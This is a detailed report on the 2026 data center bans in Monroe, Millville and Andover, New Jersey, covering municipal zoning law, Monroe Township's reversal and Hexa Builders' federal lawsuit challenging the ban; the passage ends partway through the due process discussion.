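# The 2026 data center bans in Monroe, Millville and Andover, New Jersey

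## How a New Jersey town can prohibit a land use

Three New Jersey municipalities banned data centers in spring 2026. Data centers are buildings that house the servers that run cloud services and artificial intelligence, along with their power and cooling equipment. Monroe Township in Gloucester County voted for its ban on April 22, Millville in Cumberland County on May 19, and Andover Township in Sussex County on May 28. All three acted by ordinance, a local law that a governing body introduces at one public meeting and adopts at a later one after a hearing.

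The data centers in dispute are large and mostly meant for AI. Developers describe them in megawatts of electric power as well as in square feet, because two buildings of the same size can differ many times over in the electricity they draw. That electricity determines how much heat the operator has to remove and how many substations and backup generators stand outside. *AI Data Centers*, by ANJEC, the association of New Jersey's environmental commissions, defines a data center as "hyperscale" if its total demand is at least 100 megawatts or if it uses at least 5 megawatts per 10,000 square feet. The center under construction in Vineland, which New Jersey 101.5 puts at 2.6 million square feet and an expected 300 megawatts, qualifies on total demand but not on density, at little more than 1 megawatt per 10,000 square feet. A building of 27,000 square feet, about a hundredth of the size, would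 qualify on density at 13.5 megawatts.

### Home rule and the power to zone

New Jersey leaves most decisions about land to its municipalities, a tradition called home rule. NJ Spotlight News traces it to 1917 and says it has kept out garbage dumps, hazardous waste sites, marijuana dispensaries and state-mandated affordable housing. But towns get their zoning power from the state, which can narrow it. The New Jersey Legislature's *Municipal Land Use Law* (1975) grants that power and sets the procedure towns must follow.

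Matthew Hale, a political scientist at Seton Hall University, said in *Dozens of NJ towns are banning data centers* (Hayes, 2026) that towns with bans stand on firm legal ground because the statute puts municipal control first. In South Jersey Media's *To be clear, data centers are banned here*, an official of a South Jersey township that adopted its own ban on May 11 argued that a zoning ordinance can prohibit data centers because they are not a constitutionally protected use. Towns probably do have this power, but a judge can still strike down a particular ordinance as arbitrary, as a developer has asked a court to do in Andover.

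The New Jersey Legislature's *Power to zone* (2023), section 40:55D-62, lets a governing body regulate "the nature and extent of the uses of land", but requires it to draw the ordinance with reasonable consideration to the character of each district and its suitability for particular uses. If a ban treats farmland and an industrial park alike, a challenger can argue that the council did not consider the districts. The council's best answer is usually its master plan, the town's official planning document, with which its zoning must be substantially consistent. A council may depart from the plan only if a majority of its full authorized membership votes to do so and it records its reasons.

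Section 40:55D-62 also prohibits zoning by initiative or referendum, so residents who want a ban have to persuade a majority of a small elected body. A public meeting is the obvious place to do it.

### From introduction to effective date

A zoning change, whether it adds a use or prohibits one, goes through the same steps.

1. The governing body, a council or a township committee, votes to introduce the ordinance. Monroe's council did this on April 8. In Hardyston, near Andover, all five council members approved a ban on first reading on May 27 and set the second reading and hearing for June 24, the Township Journal reported.
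2. The governing body refers the draft to the planning board, which some towns call a land use board. Under sections 40:55D-26 and 40:55D-64 the board has 35 days to report any conflict with the master plan and to make recommendations.
3. The municipal clerk gives notice at least ten days before the hearing to the county planning board and to others whom section 40:55D-15 entitles to it, including clerks of adjoining municipalities.
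4. The governing body holds a public hearing, at which any interested person may speak, and then takes the final vote.
5. The clerk publishes notice of the adoption and files a copy with the county planning board under section 40:55D-16. The ordinance takes effect on the date that its own text provides. For Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:25-2026* (2026) that meant 20 days after publication, so a ban that the council approved on April 22 could not bind anyone before May 12.

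Outsiders tend to miss the referral step, in which the land use board reviews a proposed ban. In *Resolution 2026-8* (2026), Bass River Township's land use board recorded that it had held a hearing on July 15 and found a proposed ban substantially consistent with the master plan because data centers use a great deal of electricity and water. The board gives advice but cannot veto a ban. Jackson Township's council adopted its ban by 4 votes to 1 in August, although a recent planning board decision had made some people fear that it would fail, according to *Jackson Votes To Ban Data Centers* (Vosseller, 2026).

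Monroe held its hearing only 14 days after introducing the ordinance, so its planning board had far less than the usual 35 days to report before the vote. The ordinance contains no instruction to refer the draft to the board, although a council can make a referral without writing it into the ordinance.

A use that a town's zoning code does not list is generally not allowed, even without a ban. The Pinelands Alliance (2026), a conservation group for the forested Pinelands region of southern New Jersey, says that data centers are not allowed there by default and that a town has to pass an ordinance to add them. A town may still want an express ban because it makes it harder for an owner to argue that a data center is a kind of warehouse or light industry. Even with a ban, a landowner can ask the local board for a use variance, an exception for special reasons under section 40:55D-70(d), and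 a later council can repeal the ban by going through the same five steps.

### Redevelopment plans

Ordinary zoning divides a whole town into districts. A redevelopment plan sets land-use rules for one designated area, and councils often adopt it with a particular developer in mind. Under the New Jersey Legislature's *Local Redevelopment and Housing Law* (1992), the plan either replaces the ordinary zoning in that area or applies on top of it, so a use that the zoning code prohibits can become legal in that area only.

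To designate an area "in need of redevelopment", the council first asks the planning board to investigate whether it meets the criteria in section 40A:12A-5, most of which describe decay, such as unsafe buildings, abandoned factories and offices that have been largely empty for two years. The board holds a hearing and makes a recommendation, and the council decides by resolution (section 40A:12A-6). The council then adopts the plan by ordinance, after the planning board has had 45 days to compare it with the master plan (section 40A:12A-7). The council can also base a plan on a separate designation, "in need of rehabilitation".

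One of the criteria covers vacant land that has stayed unimproved for ten years and is unlikely to be developed with private capital because of its location, access, topography or soil. The Pinelands Alliance objects in *Data Center Victories* (2026) that towns in rural South Jersey use a law against blight to rezone forests and farms, and it supports a bill, S1857/A177, that would exclude farmland from both designations. The master plan check is a weak obstacle here because the township writes its own account of consistency. A New Jersey appellate opinion quotes a township that wanted a warehouse in its rehabilitation area. The township cited the easy access to the Turnpike and Interstate 295 and concluded that the plan did not conflict with its goals for farmland preservation.

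Neighbors also get less notice of a redevelopment plan than of an ordinary rezoning. When a council changes the classification or boundaries of a zoning district, section 40:55D-62.1 of the Municipal Land Use Law generally entitles owners within 200 feet to individual notice. For a redevelopment plan or an amendment to one, the Legislature required only the notice that any ordinance needs. Grace (2026), in *Data Centers Invading NJ Through Redevelopment Loophole*, complains that redevelopment designations often bypass standard notice requirements. This is a little unfair, because before a designation the board must publish two newspaper notices and write to the owners of parcels inside the area. The complaint applies much better to later amendments of a plan, which may be the only change a town has to make to allow a data center.

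In 2025 both Monroe and Manchester, a township in Ocean County, added data centers as a permitted use in a redevelopment area, according to the Pinelands Commission, the state agency that reviews local zoning in the region. An owner may pursue a permitted use without special permission, so a town can open or close a site to data centers by changing one line in its list of permitted uses. On August 24, Manchester introduced an ordinance to remove data centers from its list (Manchester Township, 2026).

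The next stage after such a change is site plan approval, in which the planning board reviews the layout of a particular project. Under sections 40:55D-37 and 40:55D-38, the board considers matters such as streets, drainage, water supply and conformity with the zoning. The council has already decided whether to allow the use there, but neighbors often receive their first letter at this stage. The Pinelands Alliance reports that Monroe residents who came to a planning board meeting in January 2026 heard that they were too late. Mayor Gregory Wolfe replied that the township had advertised the meeting on the zoning change in June 2025 and that no residents had come. Both accounts may be true, since few people read legal advertisements.

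### Payments in lieu of taxes

Redevelopment also lets a council negotiate a PILOT, or payment in lieu of taxes, which a project's owner pays each year instead of ordinary property tax. A separate tax-exemption statute, which begins at section 40A:20-1, authorizes long-term PILOTs. The council and the developer sign a financial agreement lasting up to 30 years, during which the new buildings are exempt from ordinary property tax and the owner pays an annual charge based on the project's revenue or cost.

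A long-term payment in lieu of taxes (PILOT) can bring a municipality more money than ordinary property tax, even when the developer pays less. The municipality shares ordinary property tax with the county and the school district, and schools usually take the largest part. Under a long-term PILOT, the municipality keeps 95% of the charge and passes 5% to the county, and the school district has no automatic share. This is a strong inducement for a council with a large empty site and an interested developer. The state also offered tax incentives to attract data centers and make New Jersey an AI hub under Governor Phil Murphy, who left office in January 2026, according to Stockton University's *Stockton Poll*.

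### Pemberton's ban and the model ordinance

Pemberton Township, in Burlington County, adopted the state's first ban. The Pinelands Alliance dates Ordinance 10-2026 to February 20, 2026, while NJ Spotlight News puts it in mid-February. Warehouse developers had moved into the township in recent years, and the Alliance says residents and officials wanted to act before data center developers did the same. The Alliance describes a ban on building and operating data centers and mentions no limits, but the Pinelands Commission lists it as a ban in Pemberton's industrial zones.

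New Brunswick's council had taken a narrower step that same week. It voted unanimously to remove data centers from the permitted uses in one redevelopment plan and to restore plans for a park, nine days after city officials disclosed a developer's proposal. Food & Water Watch's *New Brunswick City Council Rejects Data Center* (2026) dates the vote to Wednesday, February 18, while New Jersey 101.5 gives February 19. Pemberton's ordinance went further by explicitly prohibiting data centers, and it gave other councils a precedent. Before Pemberton acted, Monroe's mayor had told campaigners that no New Jersey town had fully banned data centers "for a reason".

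Councils could also copy a model ordinance from the Pinelands Alliance (2026), which is close to a finished law, with blanks for the town's name, code sections and meeting dates. Most of the wording comes from the model that Warren County (2026) circulated in January. The Pinelands Alliance quotes the director of the New Jersey Highlands Coalition, who credits that earlier text to County Commissioner Jim Kern. The Alliance made small changes that suit the text to more places, such as dropping "rural" from "rural character" and adding cities to the list of possible adopters.

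The operative part of the model ordinance is only a definition and one new entry in the town's list of non-permitted uses, which covers all data centers "and any and all uses related to the same". The rest is findings, legal boilerplate and instructions to the clerk about notice, referral and filing, with the statutory sections already filled in. A small town with a part-time attorney could adopt it with very little drafting. Monroe's council copied the main definition word for word and made additions, including an exception for server rooms of up to 2% of the floor area or 2,000 square feet, whichever is less, in hospitals, schools and similar buildings.

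Copying the model ordinance can leave a town's ban open to challenge. The model's findings concern very large facilities, which use 3 to 5 million gallons of water a day or need 300 megawatts, and their stated basis is "preliminary" data that state legislators had cited. The ban has no minimum size, however, so it also covers a modest building of servers. A developer could argue that the findings do not justify a ban this broad, and that a council that adopted the same findings as dozens of others never studied its own districts. A town could better answer these arguments if it added evidence from its own master plan and planning board.

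ANJEC also links to a model siting ordinance from the New Jersey Sierra Club and a model moratorium from the New Jersey Environmental Justice Alliance. A moratorium suspends approvals temporarily, and the Pinelands Alliance has suggested one of about three years. But section 40:55D-90 of the Municipal Land Use Law allows a town to suspend development applications only when a qualified health professional certifies a clear and imminent danger to health, and then for no more than six months. A council that wants more time to decide can more easily pass a permanent ban and repeal it later.

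## Monroe Township: from permitted use to township-wide ban

For about thirteen months, Monroe Township allowed data centers on one site, a tract of farmland at 3043 Black Horse Pike in Williamstown. The owner is Hexa Builders, a real estate developer based in Princeton. In January 2026 the planning board approved two warehouses there and no data center. Residents suspected that one of the warehouses would later become a data center, and Hexa did want one on the site.

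### The Hexa site and the 2025 amendment

Hexa obtained the land in a $5 million transfer in 2022, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026). Its lawyer, Jim Maley, told the paper that the site already had approval for hundreds of homes but that the township chose a different plan. On September 29, 2022, the council adopted the Hexa Builders Redevelopment Plan, which allowed warehouse, storage and distribution buildings on three lots. The Pinelands Commission required changes. The council adopted a revised plan in February 2023, according to a summary of the court papers in *New Jersey Data Center Bans Draw a Second Developer Lawsuit* (McKillop, 2026).

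News reports give different sizes for the site. The Inquirer puts the 2022 transfer at about 170 acres, while CBS News' *Monroe Township, New Jersey, bans data centers after concern from residents* gives 159 acres for the redevelopment area. Both could be correct if Hexa bought some land outside the area. The township's ordinances identify the area only by block and lot numbers, but 159 acres is the safer figure for the land they regulate.

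Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:02-2025* (2025), which the council introduced on January 22, 2025, added data centers to the plan's permitted uses. The amendment also permitted the equipment that a large data center needs, such as substations, cooling towers and backup generators with their own fuel storage, and "utility-scale on-site electrical generation". Its stated aim was a "more expansive opportunity for development of the property", and it set no limits on noise or water use.

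Maley told the Inquirer that market interest began before the council acted. Councilman John Valentine, who later led the opposition on the council, had no objection at first. He told Zaffarese, in *Data Center in Monroe Twp. Shuttered Before Development Starts*, that he had expected a very large warehouse to bring 700 or 800 trucks around the clock and a data center to bring perhaps 20 employees. "I didn't know what a data center was," he said. On traffic alone, he was probably right to prefer the data center.

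The council adopted the data center amendment on March 12, 2025, nine days after the planning board found it consistent with the master plan, according to the recitals of Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:17-2025* (2025). Zaffarese and the Pinelands Alliance both date the change to June 2025, probably because they confused it with O:17-2025 itself, a further amendment to the same plan that the council scheduled for a final vote on June 25.

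Mayor Gregory Wolfe later expressed disappointment that no residents had come to the advertised meeting in June 2025, but the council had already voted more than three months earlier to make data centers a permitted use.

Mark Pesotski, a neighbor, argues that the whole plan is void. He told a Pinelands Commission committee in March 2026 that the township's 2019 rehabilitation designation covered only commercial corridors and never included Hexa's lots. *April 24, 2026 Committee Meeting* (Berg, 2026) reproduces his handout. The township's ordinances trace the plan to that designation and treat the lots as part of the area. If Pesotski is right, the warehouses and the data center both lose their legal basis. But the Commission certified the revised plan in 2023, and he would have to persuade it or a court to reopen that decision.

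### The approval of January 8

In September 2025, Hexa applied for preliminary site plan approval for two warehouses totaling about 1.6 million square feet. *Developer challenges Gloucester County data center ban on free-speech grounds* (Janoski, 2026) gives their sizes as about 522,000 and 1.1 million square feet. Before the hearing, nearby property owners received certified letters about an application for a warehouse and distribution center. According to the Pinelands Alliance, Wolfe said residents' interest surged after those letters.

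The planning board's hearing on January 8, 2026 lasted more than four hours. Wolfe recalled in South Jersey Media's *Data centers on the mayoral agenda* that a few dozen residents spoke and were "adamantly opposed" to a data center. The board approved the warehouses that night and confirmed the decision in a written resolution on February 2.

Some later reports call the approved project a data center. South Jersey Media's *Township takes first steps to ban AI data centers*, for example, describes a possible data center of 1.6 million square feet. That is the combined size of the two warehouses, but Hexa later asked to convert only the larger one, at 1.1 million square feet. Wolfe, the Inquirer and McKillop all report that the January application was for warehouses only.

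Residents still had good reasons to be suspicious. The redevelopment plan listed data centers as a permitted use, and Hexa had no tenants for the warehouses. According to the Inquirer, Hexa claims in its own lawsuit that it had already expressed interest in a data center by the time of the hearing. People in the area were also angry about nearby Vineland, where, the Pinelands Alliance writes, a project that began as a golf course ended as a massive data center. But Hexa would have had to return to the planning board for an amended site plan before filling an approved warehouse with servers.

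Jonathan Duff, a law student at Rowan University and a volunteer for the Pinelands Alliance, found out about the site in January. He contacted every council member, but only Valentine replied. The two drafted an ordinance against data centers. Duff also changed Valentine's mind, mainly by arguing that a data center would drain the local aquifer.

On January 28 the council approved Resolution R:78-2026, which Wolfe had requested. Wolfe described it as an instruction to the township's professionals to research data centers and address the residents' concerns. In McKillop's account of the court papers, the council directed the planning board to write performance standards for data centers. These descriptions are compatible, but a town writes standards for a use it expects to allow. Hexa said it worked with the board and was "ready, willing and able to abide by the proposed standards".

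### The meetings of March 11 and March 25

The standards went into a draft ordinance, O:19-2026, which the council was due to introduce on March 11. The revised agenda, Monroe Township's *Council Meeting* (2026), lists it as "removed from agenda". The council pulled the draft before introduction and never voted on it, although the Inquirer describes it as tabled.

More than 100 people packed the municipal building on March 11, and the meeting ran past midnight. Most of the opponents had heard about the site only in the previous few days, through social media. Duff told the council that Monroe's proposal was the first after Vineland's and that more would follow quickly if Hexa built there. He compared this to the region's warehouses, which he said had spread because one community accepted one. Speakers also raised the Kirkwood-Cohansey aquifer, which lies under the site and supplies more than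 a million people in South Jersey.

According to Zaffarese, every council member except Valentine still supported keeping data centers in the plan that night. Wolfe and other council members then met with the Pinelands Alliance, Food & Water Watch, Sustain South Jersey and the Climate Revolution Action Network (CRAN), an environmental group led by members of Generation Z. On March 16, five days after the meeting, Wolfe announced in a Facebook video that the township would take data centers out of the Hexa plan and look for a way to ban them outright.

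It is hard to say how much the private meetings contributed to the reversal. Wolfe had met with at least two of the groups before Pemberton's ban in February and had seemed unconvinced. The size of the crowd on March 11 and the attention on social media were new. South Jersey Media's *Council seeks ban on data center in Hexa plan* attributes the reversal to the backlash, and Wolfe cited "a lot of opposition for various reasons and concerns". He also said he had spoken with experts and attorneys, sometimes for several hours.

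The council introduced the repeal, O:20-2026, on March 25. Valentine cast the only vote against it, because it removed data centers from one plan without banning them. "So it could be reintroduced at any time," he said. He also said, incorrectly, that the mayor could ban them on his own. A ban needs an ordinance and a council vote. A later council could put data centers back into the plan, as Valentine said, but it could also repeal a ban.

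Wolfe told the same meeting that the township had to move carefully. "The last thing we want to do is create an unlawful ordinance," he said, warning that if the township rushed, it could lose in court and end up with a data center anyway. According to Hexa's lawsuit, which Janoski quotes, he also said that officials would "deny any applications for that use" until they had an ordinance in place. Data centers were still a permitted use on Hexa's land that evening, so Wolfe was promising to deny applications for a use that the township's own rules allowed.

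Two days later, opponents took the matter to the Pinelands Commission's policy committee. Fred Akers of the Great Egg Harbor Watershed Association said Monroe's utilities authority was proposing to commit a large part of its water allocation to the data center, which could leave too little for other development. Jason Howell of the Pinelands Alliance said Monroe's officials seemed confused about whether they could prohibit data centers, and asked the Commission for guidance or a model resolution. The minutes show no reply to either request from Brad Lanute, the Commission's chief planner, who had told the committee earlier in the meeting that the Commission could not impose a moratorium.

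On April 8, only two weeks after Wolfe warned against rushing, the council introduced a township-wide ban, O:25-2026. On April 22 it adopted the repeal and the ban together. Monroe Township's *Public Notice* (2026) records the adoption, and South Jersey Media's *‘Government at its best’* reports that the vote for the ban was unanimous, so Valentine supported it.

"The process worked," Wolfe wrote afterwards. Kate Delany, Food & Water Watch's South Jersey organizer, counted the repeal and the ban as two wins for grassroots organizing in the group's *Monroe Township, New Jersey Bans AI Data Centers* (2026). E. Janene Geiss, a lifelong resident, was less sure those wins would last. She hoped the local bans had "legal teeth" and wanted the state to support the towns.

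### The three ordinances compared

Within six weeks the township went from a draft that would have regulated data centers to a ban on all of them.

| | Withdrawn draft, O:19-2026 | Repeal, O:20-2026 | Full ban, O:25-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Hexa site | Hexa site | Whole township |
| Data centers | Allowed if they supply their own power and meet the standards | Removed from the permitted uses | Prohibited, with any related or similar use |
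| Accessory server rooms | Exempt from the moratorium below 10,000 square feet | No provision | Allowed up to 2% of floor area or 2,000 square feet, whichever is less |
| Outcome | Removed from the agenda on March 11 | Adopted April 22 | Adopted April 22 |

Monroe Township's *Draft Ordinance* (2026) contained a narrow moratorium that prohibited any data center that was not "off-grid" until the state or federal government regulated the source of electricity for data centers. A data center with its own power plant could go ahead immediately. This would have addressed the worry about electricity bills, but it would also have given Hexa a reason to build a power plant near people's homes, which the 2025 amendment already permitted. The moratorium would probably also have been vulnerable in court, because the state strictly limits the suspension of development applications.

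The rest of the draft set standards for data centers. Noise at the property line of a neighboring home could not exceed 65 decibels during the day or 50 between 8 p.m. and 7 a.m., except during power outages or routine tests of backup generators. Buildings could be up to 60 feet tall and had to stand at least 150 feet from the front and side property lines and 500 feet from the rear. The operator had to commission a sound study before approval, another during the permit stage and a third after opening, and then one every year for five years. The draft also prohibited fracking on the site.

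The draft's water rule required a "closed loop" cooling system with no continuous withdrawal of groundwater. But it defined a closed loop to include indirect evaporative cooling and allowed losses through evaporation, which is how a water-cooled data center uses up most of its water. An operator could have replaced the evaporated water with water bought from the utility and still complied, though it would have had to report its expected use to the planning board in advance.

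Monroe Township's *Ordinance O:20-2026* (2026) repeals the March 2025 amendment and deletes data centers from the permitted uses in the Hexa plan, on the ground that the site is close to established homes. Warehouses remain a permitted use. The council did not mention O:17-2025, the later amendment to the same plan, in either the ordinance's history or its repeal. The omission probably makes no practical difference, because the council struck data centers directly from the list of permitted uses and then banned them throughout the township.

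The full ban covers every zoning district and redevelopment area, including any the township creates later. It also prohibits uses that are "substantially similar" to a data center, whatever the owner calls them. This addresses Lauren Frazee's concern, raised with the Pinelands committee, that developers would propose the same buildings under names such as "information houses".

Wolfe explained that the exception for server rooms was for places like the town hall and the schools. South Jersey Media reports the limit as 2% of floor area and says the council chose it to close a possible loophole, but the cap of 2,000 square feet is stricter for any building over 100,000 square feet. At 2% alone, Hexa's larger warehouse could have held a server room of about 22,000 square feet. The cap also applies to the institutions the exception was meant to protect, so a hospital of 500,000 square feet may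 use only 0.4% of its floor area for servers.

Neither adopted ordinance mentions water use, although the aquifer was one of the residents' main concerns. In its findings for the full ban, the council cited the size of the buildings, potential noise, electrical and mechanical equipment, and poor prospects for reusing the land. It conceded that technology "may mitigate some impacts". These reasons are more cautious than those in the model ordinance, which cites water use of millions of gallons a day, and they are harder to attack as exaggerated. But the township's planning board had just recommended standards for noise and equipment to the council, which gave no specific reason why they would have been inadequate.

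### Prior approvals and the offense of applying

Two clauses of the full ban go beyond ordinary zoning. Under one of them, Clause F, an existing site plan approval or redevelopment agreement that has not led to a lawfully operating use by the effective date gives no one the right to establish a data center.

Clause F changes very little for Hexa's January approval. That approval was for warehouses, so it never gave Hexa a right to build a data center, and the clause does not take away the right to build the warehouses. The clause could matter more where a town had signed an agreement with a developer that specifically promised a data center. A township cannot always cancel such a promise by ordinance, and McKillop warns that bans claiming to override existing redevelopment agreements invite lawsuits.

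Clause G makes it a violation to build or operate a data center and, more unusually, to "apply for, obtain, or act under" any approval for one. An official who finds a violation must send a written notice and allow up to ten days to correct it. After that, the township can issue a summons, seek fines or an injunction, and revoke permits. Each further day counts as a separate offense.

Read literally, the clause would penalize a landowner for asking the zoning board for a use variance, which any owner may request under state law. The township may have meant to catch only people who disguise a data center as something else, although clause G deals with disguise in a separate paragraph. Because the ordinance has a severability section, a court could strike the words about applying and leave the rest of the ban in force. The council gained little by including those words, since a board can refuse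 an application that the zoning does not allow.

### Hexa's amended application

On April 8, the day the council introduced the full ban, Hexa submitted an amended application to convert one of the two approved warehouses into a data center. The council had introduced the repeal two weeks earlier but had not yet adopted it, so data centers were still a permitted use on the site.

The date matters because a planning board generally has to review an application under the rules in force on the day the developer submitted it, even if the council changes them before the board decides (Municipal Land Use Law, section 40:55D-10.5). If Hexa's April 8 submission counted as a proper application, the company could argue that neither ordinance adopted on April 22 applied to it. The township therefore had a strong interest in whether the application was complete.

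The planning board took up that question at a special meeting on May 12. Press accounts of the result conflict. 6abc's *Data center considered despite township ban* (2026) reported that the board had "accepted" the application and would review it at a future meeting. The Inquirer reported in one place that officials denied the application and in another that they deemed it incomplete. Janoski reported that the board rejected it as incomplete.

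According to McKillop's account of the court papers, the board determined that the application was incomplete, and both sides argue their case on that basis. The board did not rule on whether a data center belonged on the site, so "denied" is misleading. The 6abc report may reflect a misunderstanding of the procedure, since a board can receive an application without finding it complete.

The Inquirer also describes a rowdy special meeting on May 22, after the ban had taken effect. The date appears to be a mistake for Tuesday, May 12. The June 1 agenda, Monroe Township Planning Board's *Planning Board Regular Meeting* (2026), lists minutes for May 4 and May 12 but not May 22.

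In court, the township has since argued that Hexa's application lacked a required Certificate of Filing from the Pinelands Commission. Hexa's land is in the Pinelands Area, where a local board may not find a development application complete without one. Hexa acknowledges that it did not obtain a new certificate for the data center but contends that the one for the warehouses was enough. Hexa's position looks weaker, since a data center can need very different amounts of water and power from a warehouse of the same size. But the site and buildings were largely the same, and a judge might see the missing certificate as a convenient technicality for the township.

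A developer can usually fix an incomplete application by supplying what is missing, but Hexa had almost no time to do so. The ban took effect on May 13, the day after the meeting, and clause G made any new application a violation. Hexa sued the township on June 5.

Some residents were still worried about loopholes in July. At the planning board's July 9 meeting, John Romano, who lives next to the site, asked who had let Hexa's application get so far. The agenda, Monroe Township Planning Board's *Planning Board Regular Meeting* (2026), lists two further zoning changes from the council, one on "Large Scale Commercial and Industrial Facilities" and one on generators. Both are numbered O:31-2026, and the one on large facilities has the same township code section number as the data center ban, 175-163.5. These are probably clerical errors, but the township would do well to correct them because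 a developer is suing it over its paperwork.

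## The $300 million lawsuit against Monroe

Hexa Builders and a related company, 3043 Williamstown Urban Renewal, LLC, sued Monroe's mayor, council and planning board in Gloucester County Superior Court on June 5, 2026. They filed a complaint in lieu of prerogative writ, the usual New Jersey procedure for asking a judge to overturn a local government's decision. It has twenty counts and is more than 100 pages long. According to Grace, Hexa is asking the court to strike down both April 22 ordinances, treat its data center application as complete and award it more than $300 million.

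Two months later, Monroe and Andover were still the only New Jersey towns that had faced lawsuits over their bans, Hayes reported.

### Why the township wanted federal court

On July 6 the township moved the case to the United States District Court in Camden, where it is assigned to Judge Edward S. Kiel as Civil Action No. 26-cv-08284. A defendant can generally take this step, called removal, when a complaint raises a question of federal law, and Hexa's complaint raised several under the U.S. Constitution.

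Moving the case to federal court looks like an odd choice, because the township's main argument is that this is an ordinary local land-use dispute. On July 28 Todd Gelfand, the lawyer for the mayor and council, sent Kiel a four-page letter asking for permission to file a motion to dismiss. On such a motion, a judge assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether they would amount to a violation of the law. If Kiel dismisses the federal claims, the township will ask him to decline to hear the state claims, McKillop reports. If he agrees, those claims would go back to Superior Court.

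The township would gain a great deal from that sequence. Hexa brought its constitutional claims under section 1983, the federal civil rights statute that lets people sue local governments for damages. A judge who finds that a town broke state zoning law usually sets the decision aside without awarding damages. If the federal claims failed early, the township could return to state court with much less money at stake, although Hexa has also sued under New Jersey's own civil rights statute.

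Hexa, by contrast, wants a state court to rule on the land-use claims first. On August 3 its lawyer, Jim Maley, asked Kiel to send most of the complaint back to state court and keep only the claims based on the Constitution. A day later he asked the judge to reject the township's request for dismissal. Maley said in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Monroe Township has requested the dismissal of a $300 million lawsuit* (2026) that state courts know local land-use law better and that a court must first decide whether Monroe violated that law. "If land use wasn't violated, that will hurt [our] federal claims," he said.

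Both sides would therefore let a state judge decide the zoning claims, but they disagree about whether the federal claims should still be pending when that judge rules.

### Equal protection

The Equal Protection Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires governments to treat people in similar situations alike. In an ordinary zoning case, a judge asks only whether the town had a rational basis for treating two owners or two uses differently. The council does not have to prove its concerns with evidence or choose the best policy.

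Hexa claims that Monroe treated its data center worse than warehouses and facilities that use a lot of water, which it says would have similar effects on the environment and the look of the area. It challenges the removal of data centers from Monroe's redevelopment plan, the township-wide ban, and the planning board's finding that Hexa's application was incomplete on this ground. The township replies that Hexa has not identified a comparable owner who received better treatment, and that the complaint itself contains rational reasons to regulate data centers separately. According to *New Jersey Data Centers at a Crossroads* (McKillop, 2026), the township relies on differences in energy, cooling, utilities and infrastructure.

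The township will probably win this argument. When the council added data centers to Hexa's plan in 2025, it also had to permit substations, cooling towers and large-scale power generation, which warehouses had not needed. Hexa can answer that the council still thought both uses suitable for the same farmland. But a council needs only a rational reason to change its mind.

Hexa also alleges animus. The U.S. Supreme Court has struck down laws that had no purpose except to harm an unpopular group, so proof of animus can defeat a rational basis. Hexa's complaint quotes Mayor Gregory Wolfe telling the March 25 meeting that "we're going to do everything in our power to stop all data centers". That shows hostility to a kind of building, but almost any council that bans a kind of building is hostile to it. Hexa's other allegation, that officials improperly altered the standards for reviewing its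 application, is more promising because it concerns Hexa's own treatment. It would help Hexa a lot if the board had accepted other applications with the same gap in their paperwork.

### The free-speech claim

Hexa's lawyers argue that data centers are "a medium of expression" because people need them for email, text messages, social media and internet searches, and that AI may extend this to more kinds of communication. They say a ban would therefore burden the speech of everyone in the country. Hexa does not claim that Monroe restricted the company's own speech. Maley told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the argument was an effort to adapt constitutional law to today's technology.

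The theory has some merit because a government can suppress speech by restricting what speakers need. In *Minneapolis Star v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink, even though the tax did not depend on what they printed. The Court has also been suspicious of total bans. In *City of Ladue v. Gilleo* (1994), it struck down a ban on most signs at people's homes because the city had closed off a whole medium of expression.

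The most useful precedent for Hexa is probably *Schad v. Borough of Mount Ephraim* (1981), which also came from South Jersey. Mount Ephraim's zoning excluded all live entertainment. The U.S. Supreme Court overturned convictions under that zoning and rejected the borough's argument that people could find such entertainment in nearby towns. The court might similarly reject an argument from Monroe that developers can build data centers elsewhere.

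Hexa can also point to the wording of Monroe Township's ban, in which the council defined a data center by "the storage, management, and processing of digital or electronic data" inside it. A building of the same size could still be used to store boxes. On this view, the ban singles out a tool of communication, much as Minnesota singled out ink, and leaves it no site in the township.

Gelfand replied that the ban regulates whether someone may build and operate a physical facility. The fact that data centers support electronic communications, he wrote, "does not transform a land-use regulation into a speech restriction". Ronald Chen, a constitutional law scholar at Rutgers Law School, told Janoski that Hexa's argument was a long shot. If a court accepted it, he said, virtually every utility would gain First Amendment protection, which "would make local government impossible".

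Chen also said that a data center is "not generating content". That argument is weaker against an AI data center, where the servers may produce text and images. But Hexa would be the landlord, and it has no tenant whose speech it could describe to the court.

A more serious obstacle for Hexa is *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986), in which the Supreme Court let New York close a bookstore because people were using it for prostitution. The closure made it harder to sell books there, but the state was enforcing a general law against conduct unrelated to expression. Monroe can argue that noise, substations and cooling equipment are also unrelated to expression. The bans in Mount Ephraim and Ladue stopped dancing and signs, which were themselves expression, whereas a Monroe resident can still send the same emails through servers elsewhere. Unless Hexa can show that the ban causes someone to communicate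 less, its free-speech claim will probably fail.

### The friend-of-the-court brief

Hexa's theory drew opposition from outside New Jersey. On November 10, organizations and law professors filed an amicus brief, which gives a judge the views of people who are not parties to a case. Tech Justice Law (2026), which sues over harm from technology products, organized the brief, and Olivier Sylvain of Fordham University and Laura Bingham of Temple University co-wrote it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) lists five professors and six organizations as signatories, including itself, the Open Markets Institute and the Institute for Local Self-Reliance.

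They argue that building or operating a data center does not express anything. They describe data centers as general-purpose infrastructure and say a town should be able to weigh a large facility's water use, energy use and noise without having to satisfy the First Amendment. Otherwise, they say, judges would have to apply free-speech law to the zoning of power plants and warehouses. Meetali Jain, the director of Tech Justice Law, said that Monroe's residents had used their own freedom of speech to oppose data centers and that "Hexa Builders' bricks do not have that same right".

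The signatories also argue that AI output is not automatically speech. That question is much more contentious, and Kiel does not need to answer it. He could assume that the Constitution fully protects everything an AI system writes and still decide that a town may refuse to allow the building.

One of the signatories, the Pinelands Alliance, campaigned for Monroe's ban, and by August it had also asked to intervene in the lawsuit in support of the township.

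### Due process

The Fourteenth Amendment also forbids a state or town to deprive anyone of property without due process of law. Courts have read this to cover the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, but they seldom use it to overturn zoning. The federal appeals court for New Jersey, the Third Circuit, requires conduct that "shocks the conscience". It adopted that test for land-use cases in *United Artists Theatre Circuit v. Township of Warrington* (2003), replacing an easier one that required only an improper motive. In later cases it has looked for conduct such as corruption, self-dealing or ethnic bias.

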